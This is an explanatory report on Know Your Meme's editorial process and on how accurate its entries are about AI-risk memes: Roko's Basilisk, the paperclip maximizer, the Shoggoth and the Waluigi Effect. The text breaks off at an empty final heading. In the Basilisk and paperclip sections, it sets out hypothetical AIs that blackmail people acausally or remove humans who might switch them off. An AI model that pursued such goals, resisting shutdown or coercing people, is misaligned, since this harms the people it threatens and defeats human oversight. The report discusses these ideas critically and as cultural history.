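# Know Your Meme's entries on AI-risk memes

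## What is Know Your Meme, and how does it document a meme?

Know Your Meme is a commercial online encyclopedia of internet memes, which are jokes, images, catchphrases and video formats that people copy, alter and pass on. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind, much as genes pass between generations. Each meme on Know Your Meme has its own page, called an entry, that explains where it came from and how it spread.

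A few of the site's thousands of entries are about dangerous or unruly AI. Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The paperclip maximizer is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. The Shoggoth with a smiley face represents a chatbot as a tentacled monster in a friendly mask. The Waluigi Effect is the idea that training a chatbot towards one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Many people who look up a meme on Know Your Meme read nothing else about it, so it matters who writes these pages and what checking they do.

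### From web show to media company

Know Your Meme grew out of Rocketboom, a daily web show. Rocketboom's staff made the first "Know Your Meme" segments in December 2007 as filler for their holiday break, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2010). Presenters in lab coats explained the story behind a meme. One of them, Jamie Wilkinson, had been keeping a personal database of memes, which became the show's online companion in 2008. Wilkinson, writing as jamiedubs in *Know Your Meme*, counted eight entries in the database in February 2009 and 3,524 in November 2010.

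The Cheezburger Network, the company behind the cat-picture blog I Can Has Cheezburger?, bought the site from Rocketboom's Andrew Baron in March 2011. Baron would not give the price, but Tubefilter's *‘Know Your Meme’ Acquired By Cheezburger in Seven-Figure Deal* (2011) quotes him calling it a "super seven figure deal". In 2016 a group of Israeli advertising-technology veterans under Jacob Nizri bought Cheezburger, as AdExchanger's *Even Programmatic Pubs Need Scale To Survive* reported, and combined it with the humor site eBaum's World in a company called Literally Media. The merger was meant to attract advertisers, according to MediaPost's *Literally Media Buys Cheezburger To Reach Millennials*. Literally Media still listed Know Your Meme among its brands in September 2025.

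Don Caldwell joined in July 2010 and was still editor-in-chief when he appeared in VICE's *Know Your Meme’s Don Caldwell Explains Why Memes Aren’t Just Jokes Anymore* (2026). A February 2025 copy of Know Your Meme's *About* page names ten editors, including Caldwell, while a November 2025 copy of the site's *The Staff* page names five. The team may have shrunk, or one of the lists may be out of date.

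Besides advertising, the site has a consulting arm, Know Your Meme Insights, which helps brands use memes without embarrassing themselves.

### How an entry gets made

The 2010 FAQ describes the process as the site's early staff and volunteers understood it. Caldwell gave a later account in Every's interview *The Internet Encyclopedia of Memes*. The interview came out no later than June 17, 2022, when a post on the Indie Hackers forum, *The importance (and hilarity) of internet meme culture*, linked to it.

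An entry begins when a registered member or a staff writer submits a page, which automatically gets the label Submission. Anyone can already read it, and other members can add to it by pressing a "Suggest change" button or asking for editing rights on that entry. Caldwell told Every that it cannot appear on the front page until a staff member has fact-checked and edited it.

The Know Your Meme FAQ puts the burden of proof on the submitter and lists what editors look for: search results and forum posts that show the meme spreading, remixes and parodies, and signs that people shared it voluntarily rather than because a marketing team pushed it. The submitter should also identify the point of origin and prove that the meme "spread beyond its original subculture". That last requirement is hard to meet for a joke that started on a specialist AI forum, since outsiders must have picked it up.

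Staff then move the entry to Confirmed or to the Deadpool, the site's collection of rejects. They may reject an entry because the meme never spread beyond one part of the web, because nobody reused it in a new context, because its creator was trying to force it to catch on, or because the page is a duplicate or spam. New evidence can bring a rejected entry back. Review can take anywhere from hours to months. According to the site's entry on itself, the database held more than 11,000 articles in May 2014, of which only about 1,900 were confirmed memes. The labels have changed slightly over the years. The 2010 FAQ had a fourth label, Featured, whereas the menu above Know Your Meme's *Do You Even Lift?* (2012), in a copy from autumn 2026, has Newsworthy.

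Staff mark an entry "confirmed" to certify that the meme exists, that it has spread, and that the page describes it accurately. On an entry about a thought experiment, the label is not a judgment of the thought experiment's quality.

Know Your Meme's *The Style Guide* (2014) sets out the headings for each entry. A meme entry opens with About, which explains what the meme is and how people use it. Origin covers where it first appeared online and who posted it, and Spread covers how it reached other sites and the press. After that come examples, a Google Trends chart under Search Interest, and External References, where numbered footnotes link to outside pages. A members' manual, *Guide for making entries* (2012), has nearly the same list. Entries on events, people, sites and subcultures have their own headings. Writers choosing between two names for an entry are told to compare them in Google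 Trends and use the more popular one. The format was clearly designed for captioned photos and viral videos, whose first appearance online is easier to identify than that of a philosophical argument.

Caldwell called tracing origins the site's "bread and butter", and much of that work involves finding out when something was posted. If a web page shows no date, an editor looks for one in its source code. On TikTok, the editor finds the long number in the "create time" field and uses a converter to turn it into a calendar date. Reverse image search turns up older copies of a picture. Reddit keeps its old posts and works well with Google, so research there is fairly easy. The imageboard 4chan, where many memes began, deletes threads as new ones push them down, so editors depend on what outside archives saved.

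Because of gaps like that, entries often call a post the "earliest known" example of a meme rather than the first. The style guide does not prescribe the phrase, but it fits, since a search can show only that the editors found nothing older, and any Origin section therefore gives the best result so far. Caldwell's example of how hard origins are to trace is the Rickroll, the prank of sending someone a link that unexpectedly plays Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The name comes from 4chan, but the YouTuber Eric Hellwig has a recording of a prank call in which he played the song to a Michigan radio station, possibly before anyone on 4chan thought of it. Caldwell is not certain that the recording is authentic, so the entry sensibly presents it as Hellwig's claim.

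### A wiki or a newsroom?

Caldwell told Every that the site is "not a wiki", partly because it runs on a custom program and partly because staff decide what gets confirmed. He said that in 2022 he had ten full-time editorial staff and 32 volunteer moderators, of whom he guessed about 15 were active. The site received 10 to 20 new entries on a weekday and far fewer at weekends, because by then staff were submitting "the vast majority" themselves.

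He also said that, as a rough threshold, the editors like to see at least 20 "pretty reasonably viral" versions of an image meme, or 15 to 20 viral TikTok videos on the same theme or sound. The small staff mostly uses this threshold to decide what to cover first. He has no fixed number at which something becomes a meme. He defines the word as "any type of viral culturally transmitted information", and has become more inclusive over the years.

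The site describes itself differently. Its About page reads "Much like wikis, any registered member can submit", and its entry on Know Your Meme calls the site "largely dependent on crowdsourcing". These passages are probably old. The entry uses traffic figures from 2014, and the About page still places the office with Cheezburger in Manhattan but gives a Seattle address for Literally Media at the bottom. Caldwell's account is the better guide to recent entries. By 2022 at the latest, the site had changed from a volunteers' database into something closer to a small newsroom that accepts contributions.

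Know Your Meme's *Guidelines and Policies*, which another website copied in May 2024, also reads like a newsroom policy. Staff promise to fact-check thoroughly, cite only reliable sources and link to them where they can. They also promise to correct major errors promptly, note each correction at the top of the article, and use no AI in written content. Outsiders can't observe the fact-checking, but a reader who finds a serious mistake can check whether a correction note was added.

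### How scholars use the site, and what they object to

Academics use Know Your Meme both as a reference work and as raw data. The American Folklife Center at the US Library of Congress added it to its web archiving program in 2014. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), Zannettou and colleagues used the site's metadata to label memes in a set of 160 million images, too many for any team to label by hand. A meme that the site lacks or misdescribes will also be missing or misdescribed in the results.

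The choice of source also affects what counts as a meme. Rogers and Giorgi (2023), in *What is a meme, technically speaking?*, compared Know Your Meme with the image host Imgur, 4chan, TikTok and the marketing dashboard CrowdTangle, and found that each builds and arranges its collection differently. A researcher who counts AI memes on Know Your Meme is therefore counting what its editors regard as memes.

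The most direct criticism comes from the media scholar Ben Pettis, whose *Know Your Meme and the Homogenization of Web History* (2021) starts from the observation that a meme means different things to different communities, often at the same time. An encyclopedia entry has to settle on one definition. If scholars, journalists and teachers all cite that entry, one community's version becomes the accepted history of the meme and the others are lost, which Pettis calls homogenization. To show how the site gains this authority, he uses "discursive interface analysis", which treats a website's layout, labels and wording as evidence of the standing its makers claim for it. The stamps Confirmed and Deadpool are a good example, because they make an editor's judgment look like a finding.

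Pettis's main case is Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that American and European white nationalists took up and that pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong also used as an emblem. He found that the entry left out Hong Kong, and that readers had to scroll past advertisements and the frog's harmless early history to reach the part about white nationalists. He also discusses "OK Boomer", which is a throwaway insult to some people and a serious complaint about generational inequality to others. His other examples are small Facebook groups that trade jokes about geology or crustaceans, whose meanings no general encyclopedia could cover.

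The Hong Kong omission is a plain failure. The complaint about scrolling is weaker, since entries describe a meme's spread largely in date order, so later developments appear low on the page whether or not anyone wanted to play them down. Pettis still calls the site "an invaluable resource" and a place to start before going to the communities that use the meme. In the journal article that followed in 2022, he again objects mainly to citing it without context. He wants scholars to introduce it as "a curated collection of user-submitted meme instances and partially crowdsourced definitions". That wording is more careful than "database", but "user-submitted" fits poorly with Caldwell's statement that staff now submit most entries.

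For memes about AI risk, the worry applies more to meaning than to origin. Several of them have an identifiable first post or paper, so anyone can check the Origin section against it. A single page is more likely to oversimplify a meme's meaning, because an AI researcher, a critic of AI companies and someone who just likes the drawing can all share it for different reasons.

### The entries on AI risk

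Several terms recur in these entries. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, is a web forum on rationality and AI where several of the memes began or developed.

Caldwell added Know Your Meme's *Roko's Basilisk* (2018) on 30 November 2018. The LessWrong post that started the meme was more than eight years old by then, but the musician Grimes had released a song about an all-powerful AI two days earlier. The entry's status is "Confirmed", and an editor last updated it in September 2025.

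Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry is also marked Confirmed. It is unknown when the entry was added, but the current text covers events from October 2017 and the following weeks, so it was written no earlier than that.

The user "sakshi", apparently the staff editor Sakshi Sanjeevkumar, posted Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face (Artificial Intelligence)* (2023) on 8 March 2023. The next day the site published an explainer on all four memes, Know Your Meme's *What Is The 'Waluigi Effect,' 'Roko's Basilisk,' 'Paperclip Maximizer' And 'Shoggoth'?* (2023). But the Shoggoth entry remained a Submission for at least three months, and the site used a banner to ask readers for evidence before staff confirmed it. The parent page for the whole group, Know Your Meme's *AI / Artificial Intelligence*, was still a Submission after almost 98,000 views. On pages like these, the label probably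 reflects a backlog more than doubt about the meme.

The date of the Waluigi Effect entry is unknown too. The explainer shows only that the site's staff were writing about the meme by 9 March 2023.

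## How accurate are the entries on Roko's Basilisk and the paperclip maximizer?

Both entries are more accurate on dates and names than on the ideas they describe. In the Roko's Basilisk entry, the editors misstate the threat and leave out the reasoning behind it. In the paperclip maximizer entry, they attribute a well-known quotation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to a paper he published eleven years before he said it.

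Roko, a LessWrong user, argued in July 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their spare money to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post, but LessWrong's wiki article on Roko's Basilisk preserves its main passage, along with his furious reply and the calmer explanation he gave on Reddit in 2014.

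The paperclip maximizer illustrates a simpler point, that an AI could be extremely capable and still pursue a goal that is worthless to everyone else. Bostrom used the example in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and described it more vividly in a 2014 interview with Kathleen Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Yudkowsky believes he came up with it first, as he told the podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

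| Claim in the entry | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 | Yudkowsky's reply, dated 24 July 2010 | Fits |
| The AI would "destroy" humans who did not support creating it | Roko's words, in LessWrong's wiki | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky called it a "genuinely dangerous thought" | His reply, in LessWrong's wiki | Fair, but his doubts are missing |
| He banned the subject for five years | LessWrong's wiki, which has "several years" | Plausible |
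| The 2003 paper includes the paperclip example | Bostrom | Right |
| The passage beginning "Suppose we have an AI" comes from that paper | Miles | Wrong |
| The example began with Bostrom | MIRI | Disputed |

### The argument missing from the Basilisk entry

The AI in Roko's post was meant to be benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. Roko reasoned that such an AI, being highly moral, would want to exist as soon as possible, and would therefore threaten the people who could speed up its creation. He concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. The entry doesn't make clear that his post was an objection to Yudkowsky's plan.

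Another puzzle is how an AI that doesn't exist yet could threaten anyone. By the time it exists, people have either donated or not, and torturing those who kept their money would use up resources without changing that. An agent following causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, would not torture them, because it considers only what its own action will cause.

Yudkowsky had developed a rival theory, timeless decision theory, partly to deal with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong's wiki, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it, even against an exact copy of oneself. Because the copy will make the same choice,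 both defect and get $1 each instead of $10. An agent using timeless decision theory takes the match between the two choices into account and cooperates.

Roko applied this to agents living at different times. Suppose that Alice is alive now, Bob is a future AI, and Alice knows Bob's program well enough to predict what he will do. If Bob would hurt people who sent him no money, Alice already knows it, so she faces the threat before Bob exists. Her prediction matches his behavior for the same reason that the two copies' choices match. Philosophers call this kind of influence "acausal" because nothing passes from Bob to Alice. The AI can threaten only people who have thought about it in some depth, so reading the argument supposedly puts the reader in danger, which is the detail that made the story famous.

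Most LessWrong users who commented didn't accept this. Cooperation between the copies depends on each knowing a great deal about the other, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even on purpose. The AI would also do better by bluffing, since if people comply because they expect punishment, it gains nothing by carrying the punishment out. And someone who makes a policy of never giving in to blackmail gives blackmailers no reason to try. Decision theorists haven't formally proved that last point, but the first two seem enough to refute Roko's version.

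A meme encyclopedia can leave out the dollar amounts, but it needs a sentence on why anyone thought a future AI could threaten people now. Without it, the Basilisk seems like just a vindictive robot, and readers can't understand why people argued about it.

### Roko and Yudkowsky in the editors' words

Know Your Meme's Origin section says the AI would "destroy" everyone who failed to help, but the long quotation directly below contradicts this. Roko wrote of an AI that would "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100 percent of their disposable income. He imagined it making life hell for, say, the less generous half of the people already working on the problem. He put the probability of punishment at essentially zero for a random person who dismissed the subject as nonsense. The people in danger were therefore half-committed supporters. The entry's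 opening definition has the same problem, since its first sentence covers anyone who did not help and its second narrows this to people who had heard of the idea.

The editors treat Yudkowsky's reply more fairly. He did write that it takes real cleverness "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", plainly meaning Roko's, and he complained that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do evil things. But in the same reply he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the "sufficient detail" for it to work, and he added that he wasn't sure he knew it himself. He also suggested a remedy, which was to ignore all such blackmail. The editors' summary omits both the doubt and the remedy, although they reproduce the whole reply below it.

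The editors' use of Yudkowsky's 2014 Reddit explanation is worse. They quote one sentence, in which he recalls his shock that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it online. In the next sentence, Yudkowsky admits that he also mistakenly failed to make clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him. He then explains that Roko's scenario seemed obviously wrong to him, but that he feared some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. Because the editors omit this context, the quotation suggests that LessWrong's founder believed in the Basilisk.

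After years of mockery, Yudkowsky had a motive by 2014 to put it that way, and his capital letters in 2010 do read as if he saw a danger. But the doubt about "sufficient detail" was there from the start. RationalWiki, which is often critical of LessWrong, also records that he put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it at about zero and called removing the post "a huge mistake".

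Smaller details are accurate. The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also dates the reply to 24 July 2010, one day after the entry's date for Roko's post. The ban's stated length of "five years" fits October 2015, the entry's date for LessWrong's wiki article. The editors correctly trace the sense of "basilisk" as harmful information to David Langford's story "BLIT", but they don't say who applied it to Roko's idea. RationalWiki attributes that use to a comment by the user jimrandomh under the original post.

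### How the Basilisk earned an entry

The Spread section begins with Slate's article of 17 July 2014, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". That skips the previous four years, when the idea spread mainly because Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it. According to LessWrong's wiki, an anonymous editor described the episode on RationalWiki a few months after Roko's post was deleted, and assumed that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. Because those users could not discuss it on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source for years. Its editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's project, when he was attacking it. Slate then told a general audience that at least some LessWrong members believed the premises.

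LessWrong's wiki isn't neutral here, but it makes the fair point that the people repeating this claim offered no evidence except the ban. A few people do seem to have been frightened. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had nightmares, and the LessWrong writer Gwern thought that "only a few" users took the idea very seriously. It's odd that an encyclopedia specializing in how things spread misses that an attempt to suppress this idea helped make it famous.

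After Slate's coverage, Know Your Meme's entry turns to entertainment. A YouTube channel included the Basilisk in a list of the scariest theories in December 2015, and Gilfoyle mentioned it in an April 2018 episode of the comedy series *Silicon Valley*. Grimes had already played a character called Roccoco Basilisk in the October 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as doomed to eternal torture by an AI but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. In May 2018 the gossip site Page Six reported that Elon Musk had thought of the same Roko/rococo pun, found that Grimes had made it years earlier, and contacted her. Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk" the same day.

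Caldwell added an entry only after Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", a song about an all-powerful AI. The video came out on 28 November 2018, and the entry says it had more than 400,000 views after 48 hours, so he probably took the figure on the day he added the page. The editors print the full lyrics, which don't mention the Basilisk. In the closest line, AI "will reward us when it reigns", with no mention of punishment.

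The idea had met the site's own test, spreading beyond its original subculture, by 2014 at the latest. The timing suggests that a topic can meet the standard for years without getting an entry until a celebrity gives readers a reason to look it up. This evidence is circumstantial, since Caldwell may have had the page in mind for months, and Musk's tweet in May had not prompted an entry.

The latest update followed the same pattern. In September 2025, clips circulated of Rocco Basilico, chief wearables officer of the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, talking about the AI glasses it makes with Meta. His name, which the editors spell "Bassilico", sounds like Roko's Basilisk. On 18 September the X user @richard_normal joked in the voice of a basilisk making AI "that you put on your body" and got more than 10,000 likes in a day. A second post, by @Nexuist, got more than 3,000. A staff editor updated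 the entry the next morning, and the site published a guide, *Why Are People Freaking Out About 'Rocco Bassilico'* (2025).

The guide is better than the entry on one point, since it says that people who have never heard of the AI are safe, but it is careless on others. Its writer puts a reworded version of the joke in quotation marks and describes people in the tech world as "spooked", though the posts it shows are people joking about a name. The entry's opening definition now has three sentences, including one about Basilico but still none about decision theory.

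### A 2014 quotation in a 2003 paper

In the Origin section of the paperclip entry, Know Your Meme's editors introduce Bostrom's 2003 paper and then give a block quotation beginning "Suppose we have an AI whose only goal". In the quotation, the AI realizes that it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. The footnote links to the paper on Bostrom's website, but the paper doesn't contain the passage.

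Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in the paper. He first uses them to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, so that the AI turns the whole planet, and then more and more of space, into factories for paperclips.

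The missing passage is Bostrom's verbatim answer to Miles, who had asked why an AI that wants to improve itself and acquire resources would be dangerous. She then asked whether programmers could limit it to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the AI would then try to maximize the probability of having made exactly the right number. It would still have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off, and it might build a counting device the size of a planet.

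The words are Bostrom's own, but the mistake matters because the argument about atoms in human bodies does not appear in the 2003 paper, and his advice changed between 2003 and 2014. In 2003 he thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. In 2014 he told Miles that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely, though he doubted that anyone could arrange a pause. Anyone who dates the entry's quotation to 2003 will attribute his later, gloomier views to the earlier paper.

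The wrong attribution appears in a copy of the entry from Know Your Meme's mobile site, made when the page had 56,249 views, and in a later copy, made at 59,223 views. Neither copy has a correction note, perhaps because nobody told the staff about the error. They could have found it in less than a minute by searching the text of the page the entry cites.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

People often credit Bostrom with the example. Chen (2014) also credits him in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. When Harris asked whether the example came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. He said somebody had searched an old mailing list for him, and that if the idea began there, he was the first to mention paperclips.

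Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about the paperclip example at around the same time. In a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned hostile AIs devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and he didn't suggest that the idea was new. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it earlier. They knew each other's work, and the paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips. Either could have borrowed the example from the other, perhaps in conversation.

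The edit history of LessWrong's page on the subject shows the same uncertainty. Its editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Know Your Meme's editors could reasonably call Bostrom's paper the earliest known formal publication, but they present it as the origin and don't mention that the origin is disputed.

The two men also used the example to make different points. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had imagined people losing control of an AI's goal. The goal might as well be random, and what best satisfies it happens to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip, which nobody asked for. In his view, the story then "got a little bit distorted" into one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

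LessWrong's editors renamed the idea to prevent that reading, and its page is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. A historical note on the page distinguishes outer alignment failure, in which the makers give the AI the wrong goal, from inner alignment failure, in which the AI ends up pursuing a different goal from the one it was given. Yudkowsky says he meant the inner kind. The evidence is mostly his own recollection, because the 2003 message doesn't explain where the AI's goal came from. An editor has since reworded the note to attribute the claim to him. Bostrom's version, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, is a clear case of outer alignment failure.

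Know Your Meme's definition, an AI "designed with the sole purpose" of making paperclips, fits neither account, because both men described a goal that nobody intended. The editors also blame the disaster on "instrumental convergence" without explaining the term, which means that very different goals give an AI the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Yudkowsky illustrated it for Harris with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead."

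### Universal Paperclips

The entry has little on the meme's spread before 2017. It lists the LessWrong wiki page of April 2009, a Reddit thread of October 2010 with about 450 comments, a TED talk by Bostrom in 2015, and a Reddit writing prompt that asked readers to destroy the world as an escaped paperclip maximizer. Two games followed in 2017. Omar Rizwan made a small one in Python for a game jam, and in early October the designer Frank Lantz released Universal Paperclips, which the editors call "Universal Paperclip".

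Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by clicking a button marked "Make Paperclip" and invests the proceeds in machines that do the clicking. Later, a program uses game theory to learn how to dominate the stock market, which brings in money much faster than selling paperclips, and "HypnoDrones" handle the advertising. In the end, the player converts the universe into paperclips.

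Fans had a wiki running by 11 October, and over the following weeks Kotaku, BoingBoing, VentureBeat, the AV Club and Kottke all covered the game. The editors add that The Verge and Wired wrote about the concept "with a focus on the dangers of AI". That description fits Wired's headline, about the world ending with a paperclip, better than The Verge's, about the most addictive game "you'll play today". Much of the coverage was simply about how good it was as a clicking game.

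Yudkowsky called it "lovely" when he talked to Harris, but he cited it as an example of the factory story he was trying to correct. The entry has no dated event after October 2017, so it omits his objection and LessWrong's change of name.

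## How accurate are the entries on the Shoggoth and the Waluigi Effect?

Independent research supports the dates in the Shoggoth entry, but the entry's definition of the meme differs from what the artist meant. The Waluigi Effect entry is weaker. In one sentence, its writer mistakes a cartoon for a training tool and presents a tendency as a certainty. Neither page covers anything later than 8 March 2023, although the Shoggoth has since become a label for a serious hypothesis about language models.

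### A monster in a mask

The Shoggoth drawing is a joke about how companies build chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a recipe, a forum argument or a villain's speech. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand every character in a story to write what each does next.

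Developers then train the base model to behave like an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people chat with the model and score its answers. A second program learns to predict their scores, and the developers adjust the model to give answers with high predicted scores. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

On 30 December 2022 the Twitter user @lovetheusers wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, so they had modified it to be understandable. @TetraspaceWest replied with a crude drawing of two many-eyed, tentacled monsters, one labeled "GPT-3" and the other "GPT-3 + RLHF". The only other difference is that the second wears a small smiling mask.

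*Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024) gives the most thorough history of the drawing. Goujon and Ricci found that @TetraspaceWest made it in Microsoft Paint and took the monsters' outline from a picture of Gl'bgolyb, a creature associated with the webcomic *Homestuck*. They also point out that the labels are slightly wrong, since ChatGPT's base model was GPT-3.5.

Know Your Meme explains RLHF as fine-tuning an AI "with repeated instructions", which leaves out the human ratings. The illustration below that line is a little better because it shows some feedback, though still no scoring. In it, a person tells a robot called Rufus that humans usually say "I'm a robot" and not "I am a robot".

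Know Your Meme's Shoggoth entry leaves out the most useful fact about shoggoths. In H.P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, an ancient civilization creates them as slaves, and they eventually bring about its collapse. That is an obvious reason for people who worry about AI to like the comparison. The entry quotes a passage that describes the monster's bubbling body and temporary eyes as it crushes some penguins, but it doesn't mention who made the monster or why.

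### From 600 likes to 72,000

The entry's chronology covers less than two months. Goujon and Ricci's study adds a description of what changed in each version and includes one version that the editors missed.

| Date | Account | Picture | Likes in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | @TetraspaceWest | The original drawing | 621 |
| 14 January 2023 | @repligate | Masked monster gets a speech bubble | 216 |
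| 26 January 2023 | @AlvaroDeMenard | Hobbes's Leviathan replaces the shoggoth | 81 |
| 26 January 2023 | @TetraspaceWest | Color version | Not in the entry |
| 5 February 2023 | @anthrupad | Two new drawings, one with labeled parts | More than 400 for one of them |
| 22 February 2023 | Elon Musk | Monster with a chatbot's stock reply | 72,000 |

The two accounts agree on the order of events. Goujon and Ricci date the first two posts a day later than the editors do, possibly because of time zones. Both posts went up in the evening, and if the editors' times are US Eastern, it was already past midnight in Paris, where Goujon and Ricci's university is.

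Musk's post got more than a hundred times as many likes as the original before he deleted it. Readers can still check it through the editors' link to an Internet Archive copy. His picture was very different from the Paint drawing. Goujon and Ricci describe an AI-generated Midjourney image in which polite chatbot text partly covers a greenish creature.

The Shoggoth entry leaves out the color version, a serious omission because most later pictures came from it. According to Goujon and Ricci, people adapted this version in large numbers, both online and as physical objects. It appeared with an essay about language models on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and gave the second monster a greenish body and a bright yellow mask. The entry does include a Leviathan joke from the same day, which had 81 likes.

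They also describe @anthrupad's drawings only as "visual interpretations", although the better-known one is a diagram of how developers train a chatbot. Arrows link the monster's largest mouth to the first stage, in which the model learns from unlabeled text. A pinkish human face represents fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples, and a smiling yellow ball represents RLHF.

In early March 2023 Helen Toner, who then sat on OpenAI's board, used that drawing in a thread explaining the three stages. She finished with its caption, "cherry on top", which refers to an analogy by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He had compared learning from unlabeled data to a cake, learning from labeled data to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry. Her thread got almost 700,000 views, while the original drawing had about 71,000 when the editors captured it. Know Your Meme's entry appeared four days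 after the thread and doesn't mention it.

Goujon and Ricci argue that people first shared the meme to show that they followed debates about AI and got the joke, and that from February 2023 they also used it as a teaching aid. Know Your Meme's editors document only the first use, although the second probably did more to spread the meme outside the field.

### Were there shoggoths before 2022?

To trace the comparison, Goujon and Ricci searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that combined "shoggoth" with words related to AI. They found 2,520 posts and kept the 1,271 relevant ones, which included 630 images and dated from February 2014 to January 2024.

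They date the comparison to the summer of 2015, when Google researchers released DeepDream, a tool for visualizing what a neural network detects in pictures. It turned photos of clouds or kittens into animal hybrids. An early example, a slug-like thing covered in eyes, leaked onto Reddit that June. A commenter asked whether the computer had "created Shoggoth", and the image became known as "DeepDream Shoggoth".

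The 2015 DeepDream pictures don't contradict the entry, because the editors claim only that @TetraspaceWest posted the earliest known picture of AI as a shoggoth and RLHF as a smiley face. The shoggoths of 2015 were pictures that an AI had produced, and they had no mask, whereas in 2022 the shoggoth was the AI itself. Still, a reader could easily conclude that nobody had connected AI with shoggoths before ChatGPT, and a sentence on DeepDream would have prevented that.

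Goujon and Ricci may not have found the earliest example either. They collected posts systematically only from X, and they note that @anthrupad's diagram appeared on Tumblr first.

### Who wrote the Shoggoth entry?

The entry's author, "sakshi", was almost certainly Sanjeevkumar, whom Know Your Meme's staff list describes as an associate editor since 1 August 2022 who writes about "AI meme culture". Goujon and Ricci attribute the entry to "an anonymous user", which is an easy mistake because the entry shows only a username. They therefore present a media company's article as the work of an unnamed member of the public.

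The "Zach" who updated the page on the morning of 13 June 2023 is presumably Zach Sweat, the managing editor. *The New York Times* had published Kevin Roose's article on the meme on 30 May, and CNBC had interviewed a Lovecraft expert about it on 12 June, but the text of the updated entry mentions neither article.

A later copy of the page is labeled "Confirmed." It links to a 15-year-old post by Caldwell, which suggests the copy dates from 2025 or later. The text is the same as in June 2023, so staff confirmed the entry without updating it.

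### What does the mask hide?

Sanjeevkumar defined the meme as the idea that chatbots' "true powers are being masked" so that companies can sell them to the public. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024), sent to a mailing list of dialect scholars, reproduces a passage in which the artist, @TetraspaceWest, told Roose that the Shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand". The comparison didn't necessarily mean that the AI was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

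The mask hides strangeness in the artist's version but power in the entry. The post @TetraspaceWest was answering supports the artist's version, since @lovetheusers had written about making GPT-3 understandable, not about making it weaker or safer to sell. Sanjeevkumar couldn't have read Roose's interview in March 2023, but Sweat could have added it in June.

The commercial reading isn't eccentric, though. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling came close to it in a June 2023 essay, which a MetaFilter user quoted in *Folk stories are never facts*. Sterling thought that the unmasked Shoggoth had "all the power" but was too tangled for its own programmers to understand, so the way to make money was by "making a cute mask" for it. O'Toole instead read the creature as indifferent to humanity and the mask as a way of pretending to care. Goujon and Ricci stress the idea that GPT-3 is a mirror,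 in which case the monster is made of humanity's own writing.

This is the homogenization Pettis warned about, and the meaning the editors chose is not even the artist's. They could fix it in two sentences, one giving @TetraspaceWest's explanation and one saying that many people use the picture to criticize AI companies.

### The Shoggoth after March 2023

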